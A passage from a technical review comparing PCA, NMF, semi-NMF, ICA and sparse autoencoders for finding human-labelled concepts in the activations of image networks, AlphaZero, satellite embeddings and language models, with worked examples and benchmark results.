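An analyst could put all 100,352 of these numbers into a single row of X. A direction would then be a pattern over the whole grid, so a dog on the left of a photograph would need a different direction from the same dog on the right. The analyst could instead give every location its own row. With n images, X then has n·h·w rows and c columns, and a direction is a combination of channels that can occur anywhere in any image.

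Each column of A holds one coefficient for every location in every image. Reshaping a column back into h × w grids gives one heat map per image, which the analyst can enlarge and overlay on the photograph.

The running example works as a tiny image. Suppose a layer has two channels and a grid of two by two locations, with these activations:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
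| Bottom | (3, 3) | (1, 2) |

In the same four samples as before, the heat map of d1 = (2,1) is 1 in the left column and 0 in the right, and the heat map of d2 = (1,2) is 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the top. The first principal component is largest in the bottom left corner, where the two heat maps overlap, and has the same value in the top left and bottom right corners.

The order of the rows doesn't affect NMF or PCA, so neither method uses information about which locations are neighbours. If a heat map forms a compact region, its compactness comes from the activations.

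Reading a heat map this way assumes that each location in the layer describes the matching location in the input. This is plausible because each convolutional filter combines only nearby locations, but the area of the input that can influence a location grows with every layer. In VGG-19, a location near the middle of the deepest convolutional layer can depend on every pixel of the photograph. A bright spot over a dog's head could therefore reflect something elsewhere in the picture. One check is to cover the head, run the image through the network again, and see whether the coefficient falls.

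### Deep Feature Factorization

*Deep Feature Factorization for Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) introduced the method that made these heat maps familiar. It applied NMF to the activations of networks that others had trained to classify images. These networks use ReLUs, so their activations contain many exact zeros, which help narrow the range of possible factorizations.

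The method needs few images. One of the image sets has only five photographs, each with 14 by 14 locations, which gives 980 rows in total. Some of the best-known pictures from this work show a gymnast on a beam. With one factor, the heat map covers most of her body. Two factors separate her midsection from her limbs, three separate her arms from her legs, and the fourth covers the beam. The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy of concepts in the network.

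NMF does not guarantee such a hierarchy, because its factors can all change when k grows. The larger solutions mostly subdivided the smaller ones, which is therefore some evidence that the hierarchy reflects structure in the activations. The factors also separated parts of the pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which was among the network's training labels, so the directions are not limited to the classes the network learned.

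### Finding an object with one factor

Collins and colleagues compared the method with existing ones on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around objects of 20 classes. For each class, they ran NMF with k = 1 on all the photographs that contained it, then drew a box around the largest connected bright region in each heat map. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with a labelled box is more than 50% of the total area the two boxes cover, a ratio called intersection over union.

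The boxes were correct in 42.9% of cases on average, or 43.5% after a step that fits the edges of the heat map to edges in the photograph. Five earlier results ranged from 25.6% to 42.0%. Scores varied between classes, from 79% for cats and 67% for dogs to 10% for bottles and 4% for chairs.

Matching more complicated methods with a single factor is impressive, but the test cannot show that NMF is better than PCA. The comparison did not include PCA, and with k = 1, PCA without centring would have found the same heat maps. The best rank-one approximation of a non-negative table can itself be non-negative, so NMF's constraint has no effect.

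The method did less well on some sets in a second test, which compared the object's whole outline instead of a box. With refined edges, it beat the best earlier method on elephants (76% overlap against 75%) and the pyramids (70% against 57%). But it scored 52% on the gymnast, where an earlier method scored 94%, and it also lost by a wide margin on the Taj Mahal and the Statue of Liberty.

### Matching factors to labelled parts

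The tests with several factors are closer to measuring recovery. Collins and colleagues marked the parts of the objects in five sets of photographs, ran NMF with up to four factors, and measured how well each factor overlapped with the parts it covered.

They did not report a recovery share, but we can estimate one roughly from their scores. Each of the five sets has four factors, and only 3 of these 20 factors have an overlap of at least 50% with their labelled parts: one for the elephants' bodies, one for the building of the Taj Mahal and one for the pyramids. The labels also favour the method somewhat, because a factor could take the combined label of all the parts it covered by more than half, such as "torso, back and head".

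The scoring rule accounts for some of the low scores. It keeps the heat map values at or above the 75th percentile, so every factor's region covers at least a quarter of the pixels. A part that covers 2% of the pixels can therefore have an overlap of at most 8%, even if the factor is brightest exactly there. One aeroplane factor consistently marked the wheels, but its overlap with them was only 1 or 2%. However, a random region covering a quarter of the pixels would have an overlap of about 14% with a part of the same size, so scores near 20% are weak evidence of a match for larger parts.

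They also compared NMF with a supervised method, which learned from labelled parts and had built-in assumptions about their size and symmetry. The NMF factors got their names from a person who looked at the heat maps of 5 out of about 140 images. The table gives the average overlap in percent, without refined edges:

| Part | Cow, NMF | Cow, supervised | Horse, NMF | Horse, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
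| Head | 41 | 42 | 29 | 47 |
| Neck and torso | 59 | 61 | 55 | 67 |
| Legs | 22 | 31 | 29 | 38 |

This is probably the strongest evidence in the study that NMF factors can match labelled parts. For cows, the factors did nearly as well as a method that had access to the labels. But the test covers only three large parts and two animals.

Some factors covered only part of a labelled region. With three factors for motorbikes, two matched "wheel", and the heat maps showed that one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. A rule that allowed only one factor per label would count one of them as a failure, although both describe a real region. With four factors, one matched people, who appear in 60% of the motorbike photographs. A list of only motorbike parts would not have included labels for them.

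Overlap also differed clearly between groups of layers in VGG-19 and was distinctly lower in ResNet-101, another image classifier. Three to five factors usually worked best, but this may reflect how finely people had divided the objects as much as how the network represents them.

### 720 factors from AlphaZero

In 2021, McGrath and colleagues called NMF an established technique and cited earlier work that had used matrix factorisation on image networks. They applied NMF to AlphaZero in a part of their study that they describe as preliminary.

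A chess board suits the method well. AlphaZero's layers have one location, with 256 channels, for each square, so the heat maps need no enlarging. The team used 10,000 chess positions and gave every square its own row:

| Layout | Rows | Columns | What a direction describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row per board | 10,000 | 16,384 | A pattern over the whole board |
| One row per square | 640,000 | 256 | A pattern over channels, the same on every square |

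Directions are much easier to estimate in the second layout, which has 2,500 rows per column, than in the first, which has fewer than one. However, squares from the same board are not independent samples, which reduces this advantage.

They extracted 36 factors from each of the network's 20 blocks, 720 in all. These probably represent fewer than 720 different variables, because similar factors are likely to reappear in neighbouring blocks. Each block adds its result to the previous block's output and applies a ReLU, so much of the information passes through unchanged.

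The team recognised some of the factors, including ones that follow moves along diagonals and ones that reflect how many pieces attack a square. The representation of diagonal moves develops over several blocks, which fits the network's design. Each block contains two filters that each reach one square in every direction, so information can travel at most two squares per block, while a bishop's longest move covers seven.

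These factors are easier to check than the parts of a gymnast, because the rules of chess determine which pieces attack a square. A researcher could calculate the number of attackers for each of the 640,000 squares and correlate it with each column of A. Doing the same for every simple property of a square, such as the piece on it or the moves that end there, would give a recovery share, the fraction of known variables that NMF found. The study shows that some factors look like known variables, but does not report this share.

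### Why the later factors are harder to read

Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Other parts of their study suggest some possible reasons.

A chess network's factors can be hard to interpret partly because an analyst sees only the current board. The network's input also includes the seven previous positions, whether each side can still castle, and counts of moves and repetitions. A factor that depends on the last few moves would look arbitrary on a picture of the current position.

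The link between a location and a square may also weaken in later blocks. The part of the network that chooses moves uses the same grid, with 73 possible moves for every square, so keeping information about a move on the right square is useful. But the network also produces a single estimate of who will win. Information for that estimate could be on any square, and a heat map of it might have no visible relation to the pieces.

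Alternatively, the later blocks may hold results that chess players have no name for. The team's probes for threats and differences in piece counts are most accurate in early blocks of the trained network, and their accuracy then falls sharply. The later blocks have either discarded these concepts or stored them in a form that a linear method can't read. NMF on those blocks would probably miss them too.

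### What the probes found in the same network

The probes found many more human concepts than the NMF analysis. They could tell, for example, whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy on this rose throughout the network. They could also tell whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. (The probes also made mistakes, which come up later.)

The two analyses can't be compared directly. NMF has to describe the activations as a whole with 36 factors, so it can almost entirely miss a concept that changes them only slightly, even when a probe detects that concept easily. The probes also had separate weights for all 16,384 numbers in a block, while an NMF direction has only 256.

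Most of the labels also describe a whole board, while each factor has a value on every square, so a researcher has to combine a factor's 64 values before comparing it with a label. A sum would work for some concepts. For instance, if a factor is positive only where a queen is under attack, its sum over the board shows whether any queen is under attack.

In this case, NMF might even have an advantage. McGrath and colleagues penalised their probes for using many weights, to avoid overfitting. They explain that such a probe might learn to detect an attacked queen only on the squares where queens are most often attacked. A factor avoids this problem because it uses the same direction on every square.

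Many of the probes were also accurate with only a small fraction of a block's neurons. The team takes this as a sign that channels specialise in distinct functions. Such specialisation makes it easier for NMF to separate components.

As controls, the team trained some probes on the network's input, to see what its computation had added, and others to predict random numbers. A similar control for the factors would be to run NMF on the untrained network, like the test of PCA on an untrained BERT.

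### Four methods on satellite data

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs on the same data and labels. The data are embeddings, vectors that a network produces to summarise a year of satellite images of a patch of ground 10 metres across. Google's AlphaEarth model produces 64 numbers per patch, and the Tessera model produces 128.

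The known concepts come from 14 published maps, which assign each pixel to a class such as cropland, road or ridge. AUROC measures how well a component matches a class. It is the probability that a random pixel from the class has a higher coefficient for that component than a random pixel from elsewhere. Chance is 0.5, and a component that is reliably low on a class counts as much as one that is reliably high. The main threshold for a match is 0.65, which is lenient, but the maps contain errors and partly contradict each other.

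The table shows the results for AlphaEarth. The variance column uses 16 components per pixel for every method. The other columns give the number of classes, out of 159, that at least one component matches at a threshold of 0.60 or 0.65.

| Method | Variance explained | Classes at 0.60 | Classes at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions | 0.33 | 151 | 147 |
| PCA | 0.70 | 153 | 143 |
| ICA | 0.70 | 149 | 128 |
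| NMF | 0.68 | 139 | 114 |
| SAE, BatchTopK | 0.97 | 140 | 116 |
| SAE, Matryoshka | 0.97 | 146 | 126 |
| SAE, penalty on coefficients | 0.93 | 111 | 87 |
| SAE with fixed random directions | 0.78 | 129 | 110 |

The SAEs explain far more of the variance than PCA, but they can use a different 16 of their 1,024 components for each pixel, while PCA always uses the same 16. When Benson and colleagues selected the best 16 of 64 PCA components for each pixel, PCA explained 88% of the variance, closing about two thirds of the gap to the best SAE. On Tessera, the same change closed half of the gap.

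NMF explains slightly less variance than PCA, and it cannot explain more on the data used to fit both. NMF was also at a disadvantage because the embeddings contain negative numbers. The team subtracted each dimension's minimum before running NMF, which can make the factors ambiguous. They ran each method only once for the class counts, so it is unclear how much the NMF result depends on the random start.

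### Why PCA's 96% is not a recovery share

At a threshold of 0.60, PCA matches 153 of 159 classes (96%) and NMF matches 87%. These are the highest figures for PCA and NMF on human labels so far in this report, but they are weak evidence about individual components because one component can match any number of classes. Under one-to-one matching, 64 components could match at most 64 of the 159 classes (40%). The original dimensions do about as well as PCA without any factorisation.

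As a second measure, Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 groups, such as water, forest and cropland, and counted how many groups each dimension or component matches. The median is 12 for original dimensions and 9 for principal components, so a typical principal component matches too many groups to serve as a label for any one of them.

SAE components look much more specific. Of the Matryoshka SAE components that separate any class better than chance, 88% match at most one group, but this includes the 80% that match none. Only 8% match exactly one. In an SAE with fixed random directions, a similar share (89%) match at most one group.

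The scoring rule explains much of this. Suppose a component is active on a fraction p of the pixels in a class and is zero everywhere else. It wins the comparison whenever it is active and ties otherwise, so its score is

p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

To reach 0.65, a component has to be active on at least 30% of the class. The average SAE component is active on only 1.6% of all pixels. If tropical forest made up a fifth of all forest, a perfect detector for tropical forest would score 0.6 on "forest" and count as matching nothing. The rule therefore penalises components that are more specific than the labels, much as the motorbike labels did.

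Principal components are more specific in a wider embedding. In OlmoEarth, another model in the study, which has 768 dimensions, they match a median of only two groups. A quarter of them match exactly one group, compared with 9% of SAE components. The SAE still has more single-group components in total, roughly 370 compared with 190, because it has 4,096 components.

PCA and the SAEs also find related directions in AlphaEarth. For five of the first six principal components, the closest SAE direction is one of the six most active SAE components. The cosines range from 0.51 to 0.79, whereas the closest of 1,024 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.41. An SAE component with non-negative coefficients can cover only one end of a principal component. For example, one SAE component is active in northern forests, which are at one end of the first principal component.

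These large components mostly describe where a pixel is. About 91% of the variance in AlphaEarth lies between patches 640 metres wide, so any method that tries to explain variance will tend to find regions first. The maps used as labels also vary smoothly over large areas, so a regional component can easily match them. Dividing all the forest patches into types using SAE components agreed with maps of climate-related vegetation no better than random compact regions of the same size did, although three of the components had seemed to divide woody vegetation into tropical, dry and northern types.

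## Labelled concepts in language models

An analyst can plot a factor from an image or chess network as a map over the picture or the board, but text has no equivalent map. In a language model, each row of X usually holds a layer's output for one token, which is a word or part of a word. To interpret a component, someone has to read the passages around the tokens with the largest coefficients.

The residual stream, a transformer's main pathway, has both positive and negative entries, so plain NMF does not apply directly. Researchers who want to factorise it mostly use PCA or semi-NMF, which allows directions with negative entries.

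The ground truth is still human labels. Some are attributes, such as the country a city belongs to. Others are topics, such as legal language, or variables in a task, such as the name that correctly completes a sentence.

### Descriptions written after the fact

In an early comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) scored components without using a list of known concepts. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. For each component, they gave GPT-4 passages in which the component was active, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of it. A language model then used the description to predict how active the component would be on other passages. The component's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

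A plausible description can score badly. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, but "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than an uninformative description would.

The team scored 150 components each from SAEs, PCA, ICA, random directions and single neurons. SAE components were far easier to describe in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA was about as good by layer 4, and the SAEs had hardly any advantage in the final layer.

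Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs or the scoring procedure may work less well in later layers. A late component is often best described by its effect on the model's next word, but the procedure shows GPT-4 only the text that activates the component. The baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. ICA was so slow that the team ran it on only about 4 million residual-stream activations. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and Han in which ICA performed about as well as SAEs. Liu and Han attribute the earlier results to implementations that do not suit the scale and statistics of activations.

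A second experiment tested whether the components carry a known task variable. It used the same task as Makelov and colleagues, in which a model must name the person who receives something. The team ran Pythia-410M on a sentence from this task and on a copy with the recipient's name changed. They then transferred coefficients from the copy to the original, one component after another, and measured how closely the model's predictions matched those for the copy.

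At layer 11, getting equally close took fewer transfers and smaller changes to the activations with SAE components than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from having more directions. However, transferring all the principal components reproduces the copy's activations exactly, whereas an SAE's reconstruction error leaves a gap even when all of its components are transferred. The test used 50 examples of one task.

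### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test built from facts. It covers nearly 7,000 entities (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with four to six attributes, such as a city's country, language, continent and time zone. The team used Llama2-7B and focused on facts that the model already answered correctly.

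Suppose a researcher thinks that certain components hold a city's continent. The test works like this:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the coefficients of those components at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", but insert the recorded coefficients. If the components hold the continent, the model should now answer "Asia".
3. Run it on "People in Paris speak" with the same replacement. The model should still answer "French".

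The Cause score is the share of edits that change the intended attribute. The Iso score is the share of edits that leave another attribute unchanged. The final score is the average of the two.

PCA and SAEs return unlabelled components, so the team trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the coefficients and kept the components with large weights. The other methods used labels to find the directions themselves. An adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict. Another method learns which individual neurons to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by training directly on edits like those above. The last two also have multi-task versions, which are trained to leave the other attributes unchanged.

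| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned choice of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Learned choice of neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Selecting principal components was slightly worse than replacing the entire activation. The SAE did clearly better than PCA, even though its reconstruction loses information and PCA's does not. Both scores are still low, however. An edit with no effect would score about 50%, because it would never change the intended attribute but would also never disturb the others.

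Individual neurons, the axes that PCA is supposed to improve on, beat PCA when the team chose them by training on edits. But the team chose PCA's components with a classifier, which can give a large weight to a component that correlates with the attribute even if later layers don't use it. PCA might therefore have done better with a different selection method. The comparison between PCA and the SAE is fairer because both used the same classifier step.

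A perfect score may also be impossible. All five supervised methods struggled to separate a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. If the model stores latitude and longitude together, a method that merges them has described the model correctly, as PCA did with the merged pairs in the toy networks. Even attributes that can be separated need more than one direction each. The subspace that the best method replaced had about 4% of the layer's dimensions, or roughly 160 out of 4,096.

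### Detecting and steering concepts

Researchers also want to detect a concept in a text and to steer a model towards it, usually by adding a direction to the model's activations while it generates text. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark for both tasks. Its labelled text comes from a language model, which answers some instructions normally and must work a given concept into its responses to others, even if the result is not fully coherent.

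Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most of the baselines, including SAEs, on both detection and steering. SAEs in turn did worse than linear probes on detection. Difference-in-means, another simple supervised method, subtracts the average activation when the concept is absent from the average when it is present. Makelov and colleagues built their label-based directions in essentially this way.

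The steering result for SAEs has since become less certain. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labels to choose and name SAE components, and report that steering with them worked nearly as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added weight matrices. The SAE directions were evidently better than the earlier scores suggested, and the problem was identifying which direction represented which concept. The same problem could explain some of PCA's poor results, but PCA has far fewer components to choose from, so better selection would probably help it less.

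PCA does not always come last among unsupervised methods. Barez and colleagues note that it beat SAEs in some settings of another 2025 benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues built to test how well methods locate variables inside a model. It still generally trailed simple supervised methods there.

### Making one concept dominate the variance

PCA has trouble with ordinary text partly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept is present in a share p of the samples and, when present, adds a vector m to the activation, independently of everything else. Then

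C = W + p(1 − p)·m·mᵀ

where W is the covariance of everything else. If the concept appears in one token out of a thousand, it adds about 0.001 times the squared length of m to the variance along its direction. An experimenter can instead write contrasted prompts, half with the concept and half without it. The factor then rises to 0.25, which is 250 times as much.

The effect on sample size is even larger. In the earlier model of a single direction in uniform noise, with a noise variance of 1 and a vector m of length 4, PCA needs about 3,900 tokens per neuron to detect the concept at all in ordinary text, but only one token for every 16 neurons with contrasted prompts. The concept is harder to detect in real activations because W is far from uniform. Any other variable with more variance ranks ahead of the concept, and collecting more ordinary text doesn't change the ranking.

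PCA can miss a concept's direction even when the concept is present in half of the samples. In the running example, d1 is balanced in this way, but PCA returns (1,1) because d2 varies just as much. If the experimenter keeps d2 absent, the samples are (0,0) and (2,1), and the first component points exactly along d1.

Matched pairs achieve the same thing when d2 can't be held fixed. Subtracting the sample without d1 from its partner gives (2,1) whether both samples contain d2 or neither does. The analyst then has to run PCA on these differences without centring, because centring would remove the average difference, which is what they are looking for.

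The contrast in RAVEL, for example, is too loose. The team fitted PCA separately for each type of entity, so differences between cities should account for much of the variance. But Tokyo differs from Paris in country, language, continent and time zone all at once, and no single attribute dominates. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) narrowed the data further in one experiment by using only sentences about units of time. Semi-NMF then produced a separate factor for each day of the week.

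When there are two groups of prompts and the concept dominates, the first principal component points along m, which difference-in-means estimates directly. PCA is more useful when there are many groups. For instance, if an experimenter prompted a model to play many characters, PCA would rank the main ways the characters differ.

In both cases the experimenter has decided in advance what should vary, so this use of PCA is closer to a probe than to open-ended discovery. PCA also picks up any other difference between the prompts, such as length or vocabulary. A randomly initialised copy of the model is a good control, as in the BERT experiment.

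### Semi-NMF on groups of neurons

Shafran and colleagues did not factorise the residual stream. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. It computes activations a1, a2, … for its neurons and outputs

a1·v1 + a2·v2 + …

where each v is a fixed vector that belongs to one neuron. The team factorised the activations, so a component is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Passing the component through the same sum shows what the group adds to the residual stream.

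They used an algorithm that Ding, Li and Jordan published in 2010. In the notation used here, it starts from random values and alternates between two updates:

D ← (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀX

A ← A × √[ ((XDᵀ)⁺ + A(DDᵀ)⁻) / ((XDᵀ)⁻ + A(DDᵀ)⁺) ]

D is unconstrained, so its update is an ordinary least-squares fit. In the update for A, M⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M and sets the rest to zero, while M⁻ does the same for the negative entries and drops their minus signs. Everything under the square root is therefore non-negative, and so is A. If XDᵀ and DDᵀ have no negative entries, the update multiplies A by the square root of Lee and Seung's factor, so the algorithm takes smaller steps.

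Finally, a winner-take-all step makes each direction sparse by keeping a fixed percentage of its entries, those with the largest absolute values, and setting the rest to zero. This makes a component easier to interpret as a group of neurons.

A limit of this kind also reduces the ambiguity of semi-NMF but doesn't remove it. In the four-neuron example, semi-NMF has infinitely many exact answers. If each direction may use at most three neurons, only six remain, including the true pair, (2,1,1,0) and (1,2,0,1), and the earlier rival pair, (3,0,2,−1) and (0,3,−1,2). Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that different starting values can lead to different solutions, and they did not compare ways of choosing the starting values.

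### Results for detection and steering

The team extracted between 100 and 400 components per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For detection, GPT-4o-mini described each component from the text that activated it most. The team then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. They took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token in a sentence, averaged it over each group of sentences, and computed

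score = log(average for matching sentences / average for neutral sentences)

More than 75% of the semi-NMF components scored above zero. This is a weak test, because a component with an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. Semi-NMF did about as well as publicly available SAEs, or better, and it beat SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. Those small SAEs were hard to train, however, and might improve with more tuning.

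For steering, they gave the model the words "I think that" and amplified one component while it continued the text. They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini, using prompts from AxBench, rated the results from 0 to 2 for how well the text expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. They kept the best result for each component.

Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, which learned each concept from 72 matching and 72 neutral sentences. Steering in early layers expressed the concept strongly but tended to make the text less fluent.

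In later layers, the comparison with difference-in-means favours semi-NMF because the descriptions came from the tokens that a component's own direction promotes or suppresses most. A semi-NMF component therefore had to produce text that matched a description of its own effect, while difference-in-means had to match the same description starting from example sentences. The comparison with SAEs avoids this problem because their descriptions also came from their own directions. The comparison did not include PCA, so it does not show how much of semi-NMF's advantage comes from non-negative coefficients and how much from working with MLP neurons.

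The weekday factors come closest to giving a recovery share for a language model, because semi-NMF found a factor for each of the seven known concepts, although on text chosen for the purpose. The seven factors share a core of neurons, and each also has its own. Amplifying the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the model's raw scores (logits) for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases.

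These interventions are good evidence that the groups of neurons affect the output in the expected way, but weaker evidence that "Monday" is a single variable in the network. "Monday" never appears without "day of the week", so, as with the pinned knight in chess, the data do not determine how much of the general component belongs in the specific one. Factorising the factors with a smaller k merged related days into broader groups such as the weekend.

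### Beyond a few hundred components

Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small evaluations, but that systematic comparisons at large scale "remain limited". Shafran and Geva, who developed the method, are among the survey's co-authors. This caution seems right, because Shafran and Geva's experiments stopped at 400 components, while public SAEs for the same models have many thousands.

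The closest thing to a larger comparison is on image networks. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) propose a method that splits each neuron into several units that sum exactly to it. They tested it against PCA, semi-NMF and several SAEs on DINOv2 and on an image network trained with labels. For a layer with d dimensions, PCA returned d/4 components, while semi-NMF and the SAEs returned 8d, or 6,144 for DINOv2.

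Coherence in the table measures how similar the network's representations are across the 100 images that most activate a component. Both measures are percentages.

| Method | Coherence, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Coherence, labelled network | Variance explained, labelled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 100 | 36.4 | 100 |
| PCA | 33.0 | 84.2 | 35.6 | 83.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 57.2 | 41.9 | 66.9 |
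| SAE, TopK | 47.6 | 88.6 | 54.5 | 87.0 |
| SAE, Matryoshka | 52.1 | 88.7 | 51.2 | 86.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 100 | 71.1 | 100 |

PCA's components were no more coherent than single neurons on either network, and keeping more components reduced coherence. With as many components as dimensions, PCA explained all the variance in DINOv2, but its coherence fell to 23.4%.

The semi-NMF results depend heavily on the network. On DINOv2, three AI judges compared pairs of components by their most activating images and preferred semi-NMF's in 78% of cases, the best result of any method. On the other network, they preferred semi-NMF's in 47% of cases, which ranked it eighth out of 12. Semi-NMF also reconstructed the activations poorly. Replacing DINOv2's activations with the reconstruction cut its classification accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%. Some of this loss comes from the team's choices rather than a limit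 of the method, because they added a sparsity penalty and gave reconstruction and sparsity equal weight when choosing the settings.

These experiments also show why few people have run semi-NMF at scale. The matrix A has one row for every token, and this implementation kept all of it in a graphics card's memory, which limited Bağcı and colleagues to 400,000 tokens. Each new image also needs its own search for the best coefficients. An SAE avoids both problems because it can learn from the data in small batches and computes coefficients in one step.

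Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models, but there they compared it only with SAEs and a related method called transcoders. DUNE's units, like principal components, have nonzero values on nearly every token. A standard test checks whether a description predicts when a unit is active, and counts anything above 1% of the unit's maximum as active. Some SAEs beat DUNE with that cut-off, but with a cut-off of 25%, DUNE scored 85.5, higher than every other method. PCA might lose on such a test for the same reason, since a 1% cut-off would treat the faint values PCA gives to most tokens as meaningful.

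## What the unexplained remainder implies

On DINOv2, PCA left 16% of the variance unexplained and semi-NMF left 43%. The size of this remainder doesn't reliably show whether a factorisation has missed important variables, because a remainder can have several causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Noise | Removing the remainder leaves the output unchanged, even on unusual inputs |
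| Rare or weak components | A few samples account for most of the error, and they have something in common |
| Curved or otherwise nonlinear structure | The error hardly falls as the number of components grows, or many new directions crowd together |
| A rank that is too small | A few more components greatly reduce the error on held-out data |
| The wrong constraint | Another method with the same number of components does much better |
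| Real components that nobody has named | Uninterpreted factors recur across random starts and have consistent effects on the output |

"Noise" here means variation that later layers ignore, such as leftovers from the random starting weights. It is not measurement noise, which a trained network doesn't have, since the same input normally gives the same activations. Unnamed components may be among the factors that nobody can interpret, like most of those from AlphaZero's later blocks, rather than in the unexplained variance.

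### How much 4% of the variance can hide

Suppose two independent components lie along perpendicular directions of length one, and each has a coefficient of 1 when present and 0 otherwise. A component present in a share p of the samples has variance p(1 − p). If the first is present half the time and the second 1% of the time, their variances are 0.25 and 0.0099. A fit that uses only the first direction then explains 0.25/0.2599, or 96%, of the variance but misses the second component.

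With more components, the gap can be much larger. Suppose a fit recovers ten components, each present half the time, that together explain 95% of the variance. The table shows roughly how many other perpendicular components of the same strength would fit into the remaining 5%.

| How often each missed component is present | Number that fit into the remaining 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 sample in 100 | 13 |
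| 1 sample in 1,000 | 130 |
| 1 sample in 10,000 | 1,300 |

A layer of a modern language model has enough dimensions for all of them. The same gap appeared in the synthetic data with unequal frequencies, where three SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted directions.

A rare component can still matter when present. In a sample that contains both components from the first example, the rare one accounts for half the squared length of the activation. It has little variance only because it is absent from 99% of samples. It would have to be about five times as strong to match the variance of the common component.

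An analyst can check whether the fit missed the rare component by sorting the samples by squared error and looking at the worst ones, which takes almost no extra compute. If the fit missed it, the 1% of samples that contain the component account for 99% of the squared error. Variation that later layers ignore would usually spread the error more evenly.

### When the largest errors have a pattern

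McGrath and colleagues used probes to reconstruct human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. The probes reconstructed many concepts, but usually not completely. The positions with large errors had features in common, so the errors were not random.

This could happen, for example, if the network and the label represent slightly different things. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the pieces as they stand. If AlphaZero's activations also reflected the next move, a probe would make its largest errors in positions where one side is about to win a valuable piece. The error would then contain information about how AlphaZero's evaluation differs from Stockfish's.

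These errors come from a supervised probe, so they are the part of a label that the probe fails to predict from the activations, whereas the remainder of PCA or NMF is the part of the activations that the components fail to reproduce. The chess result shows that looking for patterns in errors can be worthwhile, but it does not show that there is a pattern in what PCA or NMF leaves out of AlphaZero's activations. An analyst who looks for one should also examine a random set of samples as a control.

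### Simple variables take more of the variance

Components can also have low variance because they are hard to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new examples.

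In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variance in the layer before the output each property explained. The easy property explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that differed only in the easy property. When the researchers kept only those two components and ran the rest of the network, its outputs were perfectly accurate on the easy property but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard property rose above chance only when they kept at least four components.

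The network can use the hard property despite its low variance because the output layer can give its direction a larger weight. With a tenth of the variance, the activations move about a third as far along that direction, so a weight roughly three times as large has the same effect on the output. In line with this, Lampinen and colleagues found that flipping the network's answer about the hard property took a smaller change to the activations than flipping its answer about the easy one.

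Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy property first. Training it on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A hard property can also be computed in several ways, which can spread its variance over several intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first and also counted all the activity that depended on that property's four inputs.

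Rare properties explained less variance too. In one experiment, some properties were present in 50% of the examples and others in 10%. The p(1 − p) formula predicts part of this difference, because it gives 0.25 for the common properties and 0.09 for the rare ones.

The bias towards simple properties appeared in many of the networks tested, including transformers, but it is not universal. In one experiment, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour in ResNets, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training settings slightly favoured the hard property.

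PCA is therefore likely to miss some complex variables first, and these may be the ones researchers most want to find. Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs could have the same bias because they also minimise squared error.

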